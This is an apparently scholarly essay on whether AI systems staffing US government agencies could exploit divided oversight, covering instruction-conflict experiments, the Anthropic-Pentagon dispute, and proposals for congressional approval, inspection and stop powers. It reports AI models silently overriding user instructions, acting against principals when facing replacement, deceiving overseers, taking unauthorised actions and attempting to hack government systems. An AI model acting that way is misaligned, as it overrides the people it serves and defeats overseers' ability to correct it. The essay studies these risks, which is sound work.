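Models sometimes depart from instructions even when nobody has given them conflicting ones. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or changed the instructions without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 43 per cent of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30 per cent, while the other 13 models averaged 6 per cent. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, the model admitted in about three-quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement.

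This is closer to drift, because the changes concern substance rather than the order of the instructions. The admissions are weaker evidence than they appear, since a model may agree with whoever challenges it. The changes could also come from caution that Anthropic trained into the models. If so, the user lost influence to Anthropic, another principal, rather than to the model.

Researchers would need several comparisons to test whether an AI system exploits divided authority. For example, two officials of equal rank might disagree about whether to publish an inspection report. The researchers would vary the order of the instructions and which official gives each one. A system that always obeys the first instruction is responding to position, while one that always obeys the same official is deferring to that official. If the system publishes regardless of the order and of who wants publication,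 it favours that outcome. The researchers would then have both officials tell it to withhold the report. A system that obeys them when they agree, but publishes whenever they disagree, is using their division as the gridlock model predicts an agency will. It would be even stronger evidence if the system told the two officials different things to keep them divided.

None of the experiments makes all these comparisons. Laddha and colleagues rotated the instructions among sources and tested each one alone, but their scenarios mostly concerned matters in which a model has little evident stake, such as file locations and the order of steps. Pandey's tests of permission conflicts come closer. GPT-OSS-20B took the forbidden action in 28 per cent of runs when the memory came last and 23 per cent when the skill came last, so the order hardly mattered. It favoured the skill in the other three types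 of conflict, which suggests that it was avoiding a risky action rather than showing loyalty to the user. But the prohibition always came from the user's memory, and Pandey did not test whether the model would have acted if both sources had told it to.

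## Whether an AI-staffed agency could exploit divided authority

The theory that agencies can escape control when their overseers are divided assumes that an agency's staff have their own preferences, can foresee how the overseers will react, and know things the overseers do not. It also assumes that the overseers cannot easily act together. If AI systems do most of the work that civil servants did, some of these assumptions may fail and others may become more plausible.

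### How much agency work AI does now

Federal agencies were not yet staffed by AI in late 2026, although they were using it widely. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) describes an official inventory of 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. According to FedScoop, most were still in pilot or earlier stages. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, told FedScoop that the increase probably came from new uses, better reporting and an unusually large jump at NASA.

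The inventory leaves out many uses of AI. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from OMB, the president's budget office, did not require agencies to list each use of ordinary commercial products unless it was "high-impact". *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government* (2026), from Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group hostile to the administration, notes that the FBI listed 50 uses while its chief AI officer spoke of 139.

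Some of these systems affect people's incomes. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI in processing claims for its $195 billion disability programme, and the Transportation Department is considering whether some AI decisions need any human oversight. An Agriculture Department official said that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Agencies may therefore leave decisions to AI because they are short of staff, without deciding that it should have the authority.

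### Whether the system wants anything

In the gridlock model, an agency sets policy at 60 because it prefers 60 to 45. AI systems sometimes behave as if they have preferences, but the apparent preference is usually to finish the task.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website, according to DiMolfetta (*OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, 2026). Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might break into government systems without anyone intending it.

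These incidents suggest that an agent may treat a barrier as something to get past, though none involved a choice between overseers. That could matter in a divided agency, where a system intent on closing cases would do best by following whichever overseer's instruction let it close them. But the system might have no preference between approving and denying cases, and it would then lack the policy preference that the gridlock model assumes.

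An agent's conduct can also depend on the people and other agents around it. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 210 workplace tasks while varying how the supervisor treated the agent, what other agents encouraged, and what the agent's memory contained. Agents disclosed information without authorisation in 16.5 per cent of cases when none of these conditions was harmful, compared with 60.1 per cent when two were harmful and 50.3 per cent when all three were. Conduct that changes this much with the surroundings is hard to describe with a fixed ideal point. Overseers may also cause some of the misconduct, since one harmful condition was a supervisor who pressed the agent to act before getting approval.

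It remains uncertain whether AI staff would have stable preferences of their own, because the evidence that they would comes mainly from simulations. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, cite tests in which models facing replacement acted against their principals' interests. A wish to keep running could affect an agency's work even without a view about, for example, disability benefits. Hoover's wish to keep his post had large effects on what the FBI did for presidents.

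### Foresight and information

To exploit a gridlock interval, an agency has to judge how far it can go before its overseers unite against it. Votes, speeches and court rulings are public, and an AI system can read far more of them than human staff can. If this improved the agency's forecasts, it would need less margin for error and could use more of the interval.

No published experiment appears to test whether AI systems can predict how a president, two chambers of Congress and a court would react. Rauba and colleagues cite studies in which models deceived an overseer or withheld information, which suggests some ability to anticipate a reaction. But predicting one supervisor's reaction in a simulation is much easier than predicting whether Congress will pass a bill.

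The assumption that staff know more than their overseers is better supported. Rauba and colleagues give three reasons why it should hold for AI. An agent works from material its supervisor has not read, nobody can easily work out a model's reasons from its internal numbers, and the model's own explanation may leave out much of the reasoning behind a decision.

Overseers already struggle to get information from human-run agencies. The Government Accountability Office could not determine how much access DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had to systems at six agencies. The agencies withheld records, and two disputed the auditors' authority to investigate, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

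Oversight may also be too infrequent for AI agents, which can take thousands of actions between reviews. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* and found that compliance teams usually became involved at particular moments, such as the start of a project, and seldom after approving it. Six interviews in one country are limited evidence, but congressional committees also work largely through occasional hearings and reports.

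Overseers can test an AI in a way they could not test a human official. A committee that suspected bias could submit a thousand invented claims, changing one detail at a time, and compare the decisions. But it would need the same version of the model that the agency used, with the same instructions and records, and the agency controls access to all of these.

### Division that helps the president

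AI does not change the number of votes needed to pass a statute, so the fourth assumption still holds. But the gridlock interval protects whoever controls the agency's choices, who may be the president.

Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, by a group of legal scholars, expects AI to strengthen the president. Human officials may refuse an unlawful order, leak it to the press or fear prosecution under a later administration. By default, AI staff would do none of these things, and they could apply the president's wishes consistently at every level. Congress would find it harder to use AI this way because its members must first agree on what they want.

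On this account, the president gains influence at the expense of Congress and the civil service, and the agency itself becomes no more independent. The argument assumes that AI systems will obey reliably, although models in laboratory tests often failed to follow even a ranking stated in their instructions. Greater presidential control is still a more direct threat than agency independence, because it requires only that the systems obey, not that they have their own aims and the skill to pursue them.

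### A benefits system with three orders

Suppose an AI system runs a disability benefits agency. A statute requires a decision on every application within 45 days. On 1 March the president orders a pause on all chronic-pain cases, both new applications and existing payments, while officials look for fraud. The agency received 200 chronic-pain applications that morning. On 20 March a judge orders the agency to resume payments to twelve named plaintiffs.

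The agency must obey the judge unless a higher court intervenes, and a president cannot ordinarily suspend a deadline that Congress has set. What the system does depends on how its designers told it to handle conflicts:

| Design | The twelve plaintiffs | The 200 applicants after day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the highest rank: court, then statute, then president | Paid | All have decisions |
| Obey the latest instruction | Paid, until the president issues a new order | Still waiting |
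| Do only what every order permits, and otherwise nothing | Unpaid | Still waiting |
| Refer conflicts to a human official | The official decides | The official decides |

The first design follows the law most closely but leaves the system with choices. The statute requires a decision, not necessarily an approval, so the system could meet the deadline by denying applications with incomplete medical records, or it could spend the 45 days obtaining the records. It may also have to decide whether the judge's reasoning covers people in the same position who did not sue. Whoever writes the ranking has even more power. If an official moved the president to the top, nobody would be paid and the agency would be defying the court. The scholars writing in Lawfare ask whether designers could make executive AI comply with court orders automatically. This design would comply automatically only if the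 executive could not edit the ranking.

A system that obeys the latest instruction can decide little except what counts as an instruction. This rule favours the overseer who can issue orders fastest. The White House could reissue its pause on 21 March and stop the twelve payments again. A judge might respond within days, while Congress could take months to pass a new law, if it passed one at all.

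Under the third design, the system would break the president's order by paying the plaintiffs and the judge's order by not paying them. It faces a similar conflict over the applications when the deadline expires. The system then follows the default its designers chose, and if that is to do nothing, the president gets the pause. It could also look for a way around the conflict. If 40 of the 200 applicants have arthritis as well as chronic pain, it could treat their applications as arthritis cases and decide them without breaking any order.

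A human referee would not remove this discretion. If the system had already labelled those 40 as arthritis cases, it would detect no conflict and would not send them to the referee. The system would also write the summaries of the cases it did send, and a referee with 172 files and little time might sign most of its recommendations. The referee may not be neutral either, since the president can dismiss the agency head, who supervises the referee.

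The system might label the mixed cases "arthritis" whatever its orders were, so the label alone does not prove that it is exploiting its overseers' division. The evidence would be stronger if the system called them arthritis cases while the judge and the president disagreed, but chronic-pain cases once both had ordered a pause.

### One model in many offices

Human officials in different offices read the same rule differently, which is why Kim could use variation in inspectors' decisions as a sign of autonomy. If every office uses the same model, a mistaken reading can affect the whole country on the same day. The agency can also correct the mistake everywhere at once, but it no longer has a colleague in another office who would have read the rule correctly and complained.

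The overseers may use the same model as the agency. In August 2025 Anthropic and the government's purchasing agency announced a deal to supply Claude to all three branches, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If an agency, a committee and a court all relied on one model to check a set of records, they could all miss the same error, and the second and third checks would then add little. The agency could also predict how the committee's copy would read a draft by having its own copy read it first. Sharing a model might therefore give the agency some of the foresight that the escape thesis requires.

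AI systems also act quickly, and Lawfare warns that an agency could finish an unlawful action before a court could stop it, leaving people to seek a remedy afterwards. If the benefits system stopped ten thousand payments overnight, for example, some people might miss their rent before a judge read the first complaint. In the gridlock model, the agency already gains by moving first, and speed adds to that gain. The AI system benefits only if it chose the action itself, whereas the president benefits if it was carrying out a presidential order.

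### The company that trained the model

When an agency buys an AI model to do staff work, the vendor acts as a further principal, even though no statute gives it authority over the agency. The vendor can restrict the model's use by contract and shape its conduct through training. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

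A much larger dispute began that autumn between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not been written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind.

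On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that the department had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

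The two designations went to different courts. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the designation it reviewed did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The department could still choose another vendor.

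On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforced its terms.

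On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed similar rulings before.

The courts also described the vendor's power differently. The California court found that Anthropic could not alter Claude once the department had installed it, could not see directly how the department used it, and could enforce its restrictions only as contract terms. The appeals court replied to a similar point that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot keep using an old one indefinitely. Both descriptions can be correct, because a vendor may have no control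 over an agency's current decisions but still have considerable influence over later ones through new versions.

That influence is weaker when the agency can change suppliers. It may weaken further if the appeals court's ruling stands because, as Henderson warned, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same designation. So far the dispute has moved influence towards the executive and away from a company that was unelected but was restricting uses Congress had not clearly addressed. The government and Anthropic, Claude's two principals, fought over what the model could do, and the government based its case on distrust of the company rather than on any attempt by Claude to play one against the other.

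### The argument that these are only errors

Sceptics can reply that present failures are mostly mistakes caused by confusion rather than cunning. An incident at a university laboratory supports them. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a group of six AI agents in which one agent, responsible for oversight, told another not to install a software tool that the lead researcher had decided against. Six hours later the researcher shared an article about the tool and, during the conversation, said "continué", apparently meaning "keep talking". The second agent took this as approval. Over the next few minutes it installed 107 unauthorised components and tried to run a command as system administrator.

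The agent had technically used one overseer's remark to get round another's prohibition, much as Rosenzweig said Homeland Security officials kept asking until they got the answer they wanted. But it announced what it was about to do and stopped when the researcher objected. Cuadros and Maiga think a general instruction to be resourceful outweighed the specific instruction to stand down. The agent had also recommended the tool earlier that day, so a leaning towards that outcome may have contributed.

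The sceptical reading also fits most of the other evidence. When instructions conflicted in laboratory tests, their order and wording often decided which one a model followed. OpenAI's agents may simply have been too persistent, and the agents that Luo and colleagues tested were reacting to their surroundings. No system in this evidence kept its overseers divided to get a policy it preferred.

Errors can still favour one overseer, even if nobody intends it. If a system tends to act when its instructions are unclear, overseers who order a pause will lose more often than those who order action. Better models should make fewer such mistakes. But a system that can correctly follow a complicated ranking of overseers can probably also find cases the ranking doesn't cover, so fewer errors alone would not make exploitation less likely.

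## Whether AI administration should answer to one authority or several

An AI system with a single overseer could not exploit divisions among overseers, but it would also carry out whatever that overseer wanted. The choice between one authority and several therefore involves both the danger that the system will drift from its instructions and the danger that a ruler will abuse a system that follows them.

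### The case for a single commander

Experiments with conflicting instructions favour a single authority. Models often chose between conflicting instructions by their order or wording, and even a strong model did far worse with many levels of authority than with two. If the president, Congress and a court all instruct the same system, it may make a mistake whenever their instructions conflict, and a system with aims of its own could follow whichever instruction suited it. Drift is also easier to notice under one authority, because any departure from its instructions is a fault, whereas with three, an instruction from one will often permit what the system did.

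A single commander also makes it clearer whom to blame. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reads *Slaughter* as an attempt to make government easier to understand by making the president responsible for it. If an AI system wrongly denied thousands of benefit claims, the president could not blame an independent commission. But Caputo questions whether the public can follow everything a large bureaucracy does, even if the president is nominally responsible for all of it. It can also be hard to tell who within an agency is responsible, since an AI agent may create other agents to do part of its work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that officials can trace such a chain back to a person only if they register every agent as soon as it is created.

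Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, rejects the democratic argument for presidential control of AI administration, which is that voters choose the president but not the civil service. On that argument, if a national election justifies the president's control of the executive branch, an AI system that applies the president's preferences to millions of decisions would seem to be the most accountable arrangement. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Rozenshtein, Goldsmith is more sympathetic to the argument and asks why anyone should call this dictatorship if voters elect the president and the law constrains the AI. Rozenshtein replies that nobody is sure how to make an AI system follow the law, and that policy would swing much further when the presidency changed hands.

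In June 2026 the White House gave an official version of the case in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which traces public trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that this approach makes the military chain of command, rather than an outside regulator, accountable for AI. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their AI, which observers largely regard as a response to the Anthropic dispute. It rules out a veto by private companies, but not by Congress or the courts.

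Supporters of unified control can add that AI may be easier to inspect and correct than a human bureaucracy. An examiner who denies a disability claim may not know what influenced the decision, and nobody can inspect the examiner's mind to find out. Researchers may eventually be able to read a model's reasons from its internal activity, though Caputo accepts that current methods give limited insight. Correcting one examiner on appeal does little to change the thousands of others, but Caputo points out that a court that makes an agency correct its AI system improves every case the system handles.

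Caputo wants government to be both expert and accountable, and criticises the Supreme Court for sacrificing expertise. Caputo's argument about inspection supports a single commander only if someone else can do the inspecting. A president with sole access to the records could use them to find disobedient officials while hiding the same records from voters.

Automation could even weaken a president's control over agencies. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* agrees that the bureaucracy is slow and unaccountable, but warns that automation will make it harder to fire. An agency that has dismissed its claims staff cannot easily switch off the system that replaced them. The article reports that agencies classify 445 of their AI uses as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

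### The case for keeping several

In the spatial example, a president who wants 70 can order an agency to set policy at 70, but inspectors who prefer 60 may still enforce it leniently. Rozenshtein describes how AI could close that gap. The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and officials would have to check their memos and recommendations against it before acting. Staff would correct the model using the president's responses to a sample of its decisions. The president would then have an "opinion" on every wetlands permit and organic food label, including many the president had never thought about.

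Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that such a model would only have to follow the president's wishes better than human staff do to increase the president's power. Some uses would be technically simple. For example, an agency could already have a model score every asylum application, and the White House could adjust the scoring towards denial or approval.

Goldsmith doubted that a model could reliably learn a president's wishes. In September 2025 American forces struck a suspected drug-smuggling boat twice, and President Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable. Goldsmith also thought that a sensible president might want some models to follow the judgement of a trusted defence secretary or of lower-ranking experts. A single commander who changes their mind or delegates to people who disagree can therefore still produce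 conflicting instructions.

Cullen O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Christoph Winter, whose research agenda appeared in Lawfare, are more worried about systems that would never refuse, leak or delay an unlawful order. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. Engineers will have to build government AI to keep secrets, so officials may give it their most controversial work. It could also act online without revealing that it works for the government, which would leave victims unsure whom to sue.

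Refusals and leaks can also obstruct lawful policies that voters wanted. The three authors acknowledge that a more effective presidency would have benefits. Their argument is strongest for orders that a court would find unlawful if it learned of them in time.

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an army lawyer, disagrees with Rozenshtein and expects more change to come from information moving up to the president than from the president's preferences moving down. The president would consult one central model, which would draw on separate AI agents for subjects such as defence and the treasury. Keeping the agents' data separate could stop some errors from spreading. If the agent that prepares briefings invented a fact about an enemy, that error might never reach the others.

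Few existing rules would limit this model. Most restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which DiNapoli thinks the president need not follow. The Fourth Amendment would still restrict surveillance, and the Presidential Records Act would probably cover some of the model's records. Congress could also make funding conditional on keeping the model's prompts, outputs and logs.

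DiNapoli warns that a flattering model could create an echo chamber around the president. This weakens the argument that a single commander would notice drift. If AI systems carry out the president's orders and write the progress reports, the president may be the last to learn that something is wrong. A second overseer with its own information could protect the president as well as the public.

### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

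O'Keefe and co-authors proposed "law-following AI" in 2025. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that an advanced AI agent would have to refuse illegal actions even when they served its principal. The idea comes from the law of agency, which holds human agents responsible for their own violations so that principals cannot profit by having others break the law for them. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that a system check each action against the relevant law and policy before taking it.

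Such a system would refuse a president's order to deny benefits to everyone who had donated to the other party, but it might not stop a subtler abuse. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, imagines a system that combines records from many agencies, finds thousands of previously unknown crimes and recommends whom to prosecute. A malicious government could use it against political opponents and ignore crimes by its own allies. Choosing defendants for their politics is unlawful but hard to prove, and a reviewer who checked each case separately would find a real crime in each.

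O'Keefe also admits that the law will always have gaps and that a clever AI will be good at finding them. A system whose aims have drifted could therefore pursue them legally through loopholes. A duty to follow the law might also widen the system's discretion, because it could call an order unlawful when it merely disliked the result. Letting the president's lawyers decide whether an order is lawful would prevent that but weaken the protection against a ruler who gives unlawful orders. The *Lawfare* agenda asks whether the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, needs reform to stop it from approving harmful uses of AI in biased opinions.

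### Approval by Congress before a system starts work

O'Keefe's remedy for these gaps is to have Congress approve particular systems, much as the Senate confirms the heads of departments. A general law cannot define good character, but legislators can judge whether a particular nominee has it, and O'Keefe thinks they could judge an AI system in a similar way. The process would run as follows:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
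2. It bans AI from these uses by default, with exceptions for low-risk systems and for development and testing. Federal employees who wilfully break the ban, and vendors who wilfully help them, face penalties.
3. Agencies build and test a prototype with money from Congress, and brief the relevant committees as they go.
4. The president sends Congress a proposal that describes the system, its safeguards and test results, who may operate it and for what purposes.
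5. A new congressional AI office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, examines the proposal while the two branches negotiate changes.
6. Congress passes an ordinary law that permits this system and no other. The law can set an expiry date, list the modifications the agency may make, and cancel the approval if the agency breaks the conditions.

Gridlock usually favours whoever moves first. The default ban in O'Keefe's plan would reverse this, because the system would stay idle until the president had both chambers' agreement to start it. Once Congress had approved the system, however, the president could veto a repeal, and gridlock would again favour the president. An expiry date would prevent this by making the president seek approval again.

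The plan protects against a ruler mainly when Congress is willing to withhold approval. A president whose party controls both chambers might get approval easily, and the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would decide whether to prosecute anyone for breaking the ban. Passing the ban would require the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Rozenshtein adds that a president could interpret such limits narrowly or hide systems by classifying them.

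The plan relies on tests before deployment to guard against drift. O'Keefe acknowledges that evaluating AI involves many judgement calls, and in the *Workerville* experiments agents behaved very differently depending on their surroundings. A system might pass every test and still behave differently in an agency where a supervisor pressed it for quick results.

Critics may also object that a deadlocked Congress would keep useful tools out of government. O'Keefe responds by exempting many agencies from the ban and accepting some delay where the government can take away people's liberty or property.

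The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would give Congress a weaker role. The Defense Department would notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first used a high-consequence category of AI, such as support for lethal targeting. In extraordinary circumstances, it could notify them up to 48 hours afterwards. A senior defence official would approve the system, and the committees could not block it by objecting. This notice would give legislators time to ask questions, but the department would still gain by acting first.

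### Reports, court orders and tools for the overseers

The *Lawfare* agenda raises the question of whether engineers could build systems that report wrongdoing to Congress, send committees live updates or comply with subpoenas automatically. Such reports could replace some of the leaks that now come from human staff. They could also reduce free-riding, because in Gailmard's example both committees pay for an audit when it is cheap enough.

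Reports that are easy to produce could overwhelm their readers. If a system decided a million claims a year and wrongly flagged one in a thousand as suspicious, a committee would receive 1,000 false alarms a year. Congress would also learn little about drift from reports written by the drifting system, so separate software would have to copy the records directly. A president who wanted to hide an abuse could order engineers to turn that software off. Congress would therefore need to know when reports had stopped, perhaps by comparing a count of decisions with the agency's published totals.

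Automatic compliance with court orders would help most when officials stall. During the 2025 dispute over foreign aid, contractors might have been paid sooner if the payment system had carried out the trial judge's orders automatically. But the Supreme Court later suspended the same judge's order about another $4 billion, and an automatic system might have committed that money before the justices could act. Such a system would also shift influence from the president to trial judges. A short built-in delay would allow time for an appeal, though some people would wait longer for help. Automatic compliance would help against drift only after somebody had noticed the fault, sued and won.

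The *Lawfare* agenda suggests that Congress and the courts may need better AI of their own to keep up with the executive. Caputo describes a tool that would let congressional staff question the full record behind a major rule. It could show, for example, that a rule's benefits exceed its costs only if the agency places a certain value on a life saved, and then recalculate with a different value.

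Caputo proposes requiring agencies to keep a "Model and System Dossier" for judges, recording what each important AI system does, how well it performs, how it has changed and who is responsible for it. Agencies would have to give public notice of an update that, for instance, substantially changed the approval rate for benefits. If an agency had met set auditing standards, judges would presume the technical parts of its decision were reasonable, but a challenger could still win by showing a specific flaw.

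The value of this plan depends on who does the auditing. Caputo would have it done by units inside each agency, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office and a central review body that might sit in the president's budget office. The president commands most of these, so they could catch an AI system that drifts but would be less reliable at catching a president who abused it. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so it is better placed to do that, provided agencies give it the records.

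Caputo also says the plan would fail unless the cost of auditing rises more slowly than the complexity of what the auditors examine. Otherwise, the dossier will become one more layer of paperwork. Caputo illustrates the existing burden with a recent change to the soot limit, for which the Environmental Protection Agency took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction. Even a cheap and accurate tool will not improve oversight if Congress prefers not to examine what agencies do.

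### One authority to instruct, several to inspect and stop

The two sides might agree if several authorities could share the power to inspect and stop a system while only one gave it instructions. The White House memorandum already defines these powers separately. "Steerability" is the ability to shape a system's behaviour towards chosen objectives, and "controllability" is the ability to monitor the system and take corrective action. The memorandum calls for both in government AI, but neither definition requires the same person to exercise both powers.

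Stopping an AI system is technically simpler than reconciling three sets of orders. The system needs only one rule for such conflicts, that an order to stop overrides any other order. The stop can work even if the model doesn't comply, because an engineer can revoke the system's passwords or cut off its access to an agency's payment software.

However, the power to stop can become a power to instruct. Suppose policy stands at 20, the president orders an AI-staffed agency to raise it to 70, and an overseer who wants 30 can stop the change for any reason. The overseer would rather keep 20 than accept anything above 40, so the president settles for 40 instead of 70, even though the overseer never gave an order. Overseers would have less of this influence if they could stop a system only for breaking the law or departing from its instructions, and had to prove the charge to a judge within days.

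The number of overseers who must agree matters too. With three independent inspectors and the same rates as in the earlier monitoring example, 50 per cent for detection and 10 per cent for false alarms, the results would be:

| Who can stop the system | Faulty systems stopped | Sound systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one inspector | 87.5% | 27.1% |
| Any two inspectors together | 50% | 2.8% |

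One compromise would let any inspector pause a system briefly but require a second inspector to agree to extend the pause. Even a brief pause can do harm, for example by delaying benefits that people need for rent. Gillibrand's bill would require fallback procedures for military AI, and civilian agencies would need them too, along with enough trained staff to do the essential work by hand. In combat, a pause could lead to deaths, which is a good reason to let the commander decide and have others inspect the records afterwards.

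American law makes the power to inspect an AI system easier to share than the power to stop it. Congress can demand records, but the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber cannot cancel an executive decision by itself. An inspector inside the executive branch could have the power to stop the system, but after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss the inspector. Judges can still halt unlawful actions when somebody sues, and Congress can set expiry dates and funding conditions in advance.

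A power to stop the AI system also doesn't remedy unlawful inaction. If a president illegally suspends disability payments, stopping the system leaves the claimants unpaid. A judge has to order the agency to pay, and that order is an instruction. The division of powers can therefore work only if statute limits the single commander's authority and courts can compel the commander to obey.

### What each side would have to concede

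Supporters of unified control would have to accept that a president who commands the AI systems does not also control the evidence of how the president uses them. Political opponents would see the logs, and judges would sometimes halt a lawful programme by mistake. Supporters already argue that voters should know whom to blame, and voters cannot blame anyone for an abuse they never hear about. Those who reject all outside inspection would have to rely on an election every four years to restrain systems that can affect millions of people in a day.

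Defenders of several authorities would have to accept that those authorities lose some influence over lawful policy. Committee chairs could no longer direct an agency through private calls and threats of hostile hearings, and would have to persuade their colleagues to pass a law. Rozenshtein values the independence and dissent of career staff as a protection against tyranny, but such resistance also lets unelected officials weaken policies that voters chose. Its defenders would need to identify the refusals worth keeping and write them into law.

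They would also have to accept that an elected president could apply a harsh but lawful policy in every office at once. Rozenshtein points out that Congress set many penalties assuming that officials would overlook minor violations. If AI systems detect and punish every violation, Congress will have to reduce those penalties itself.
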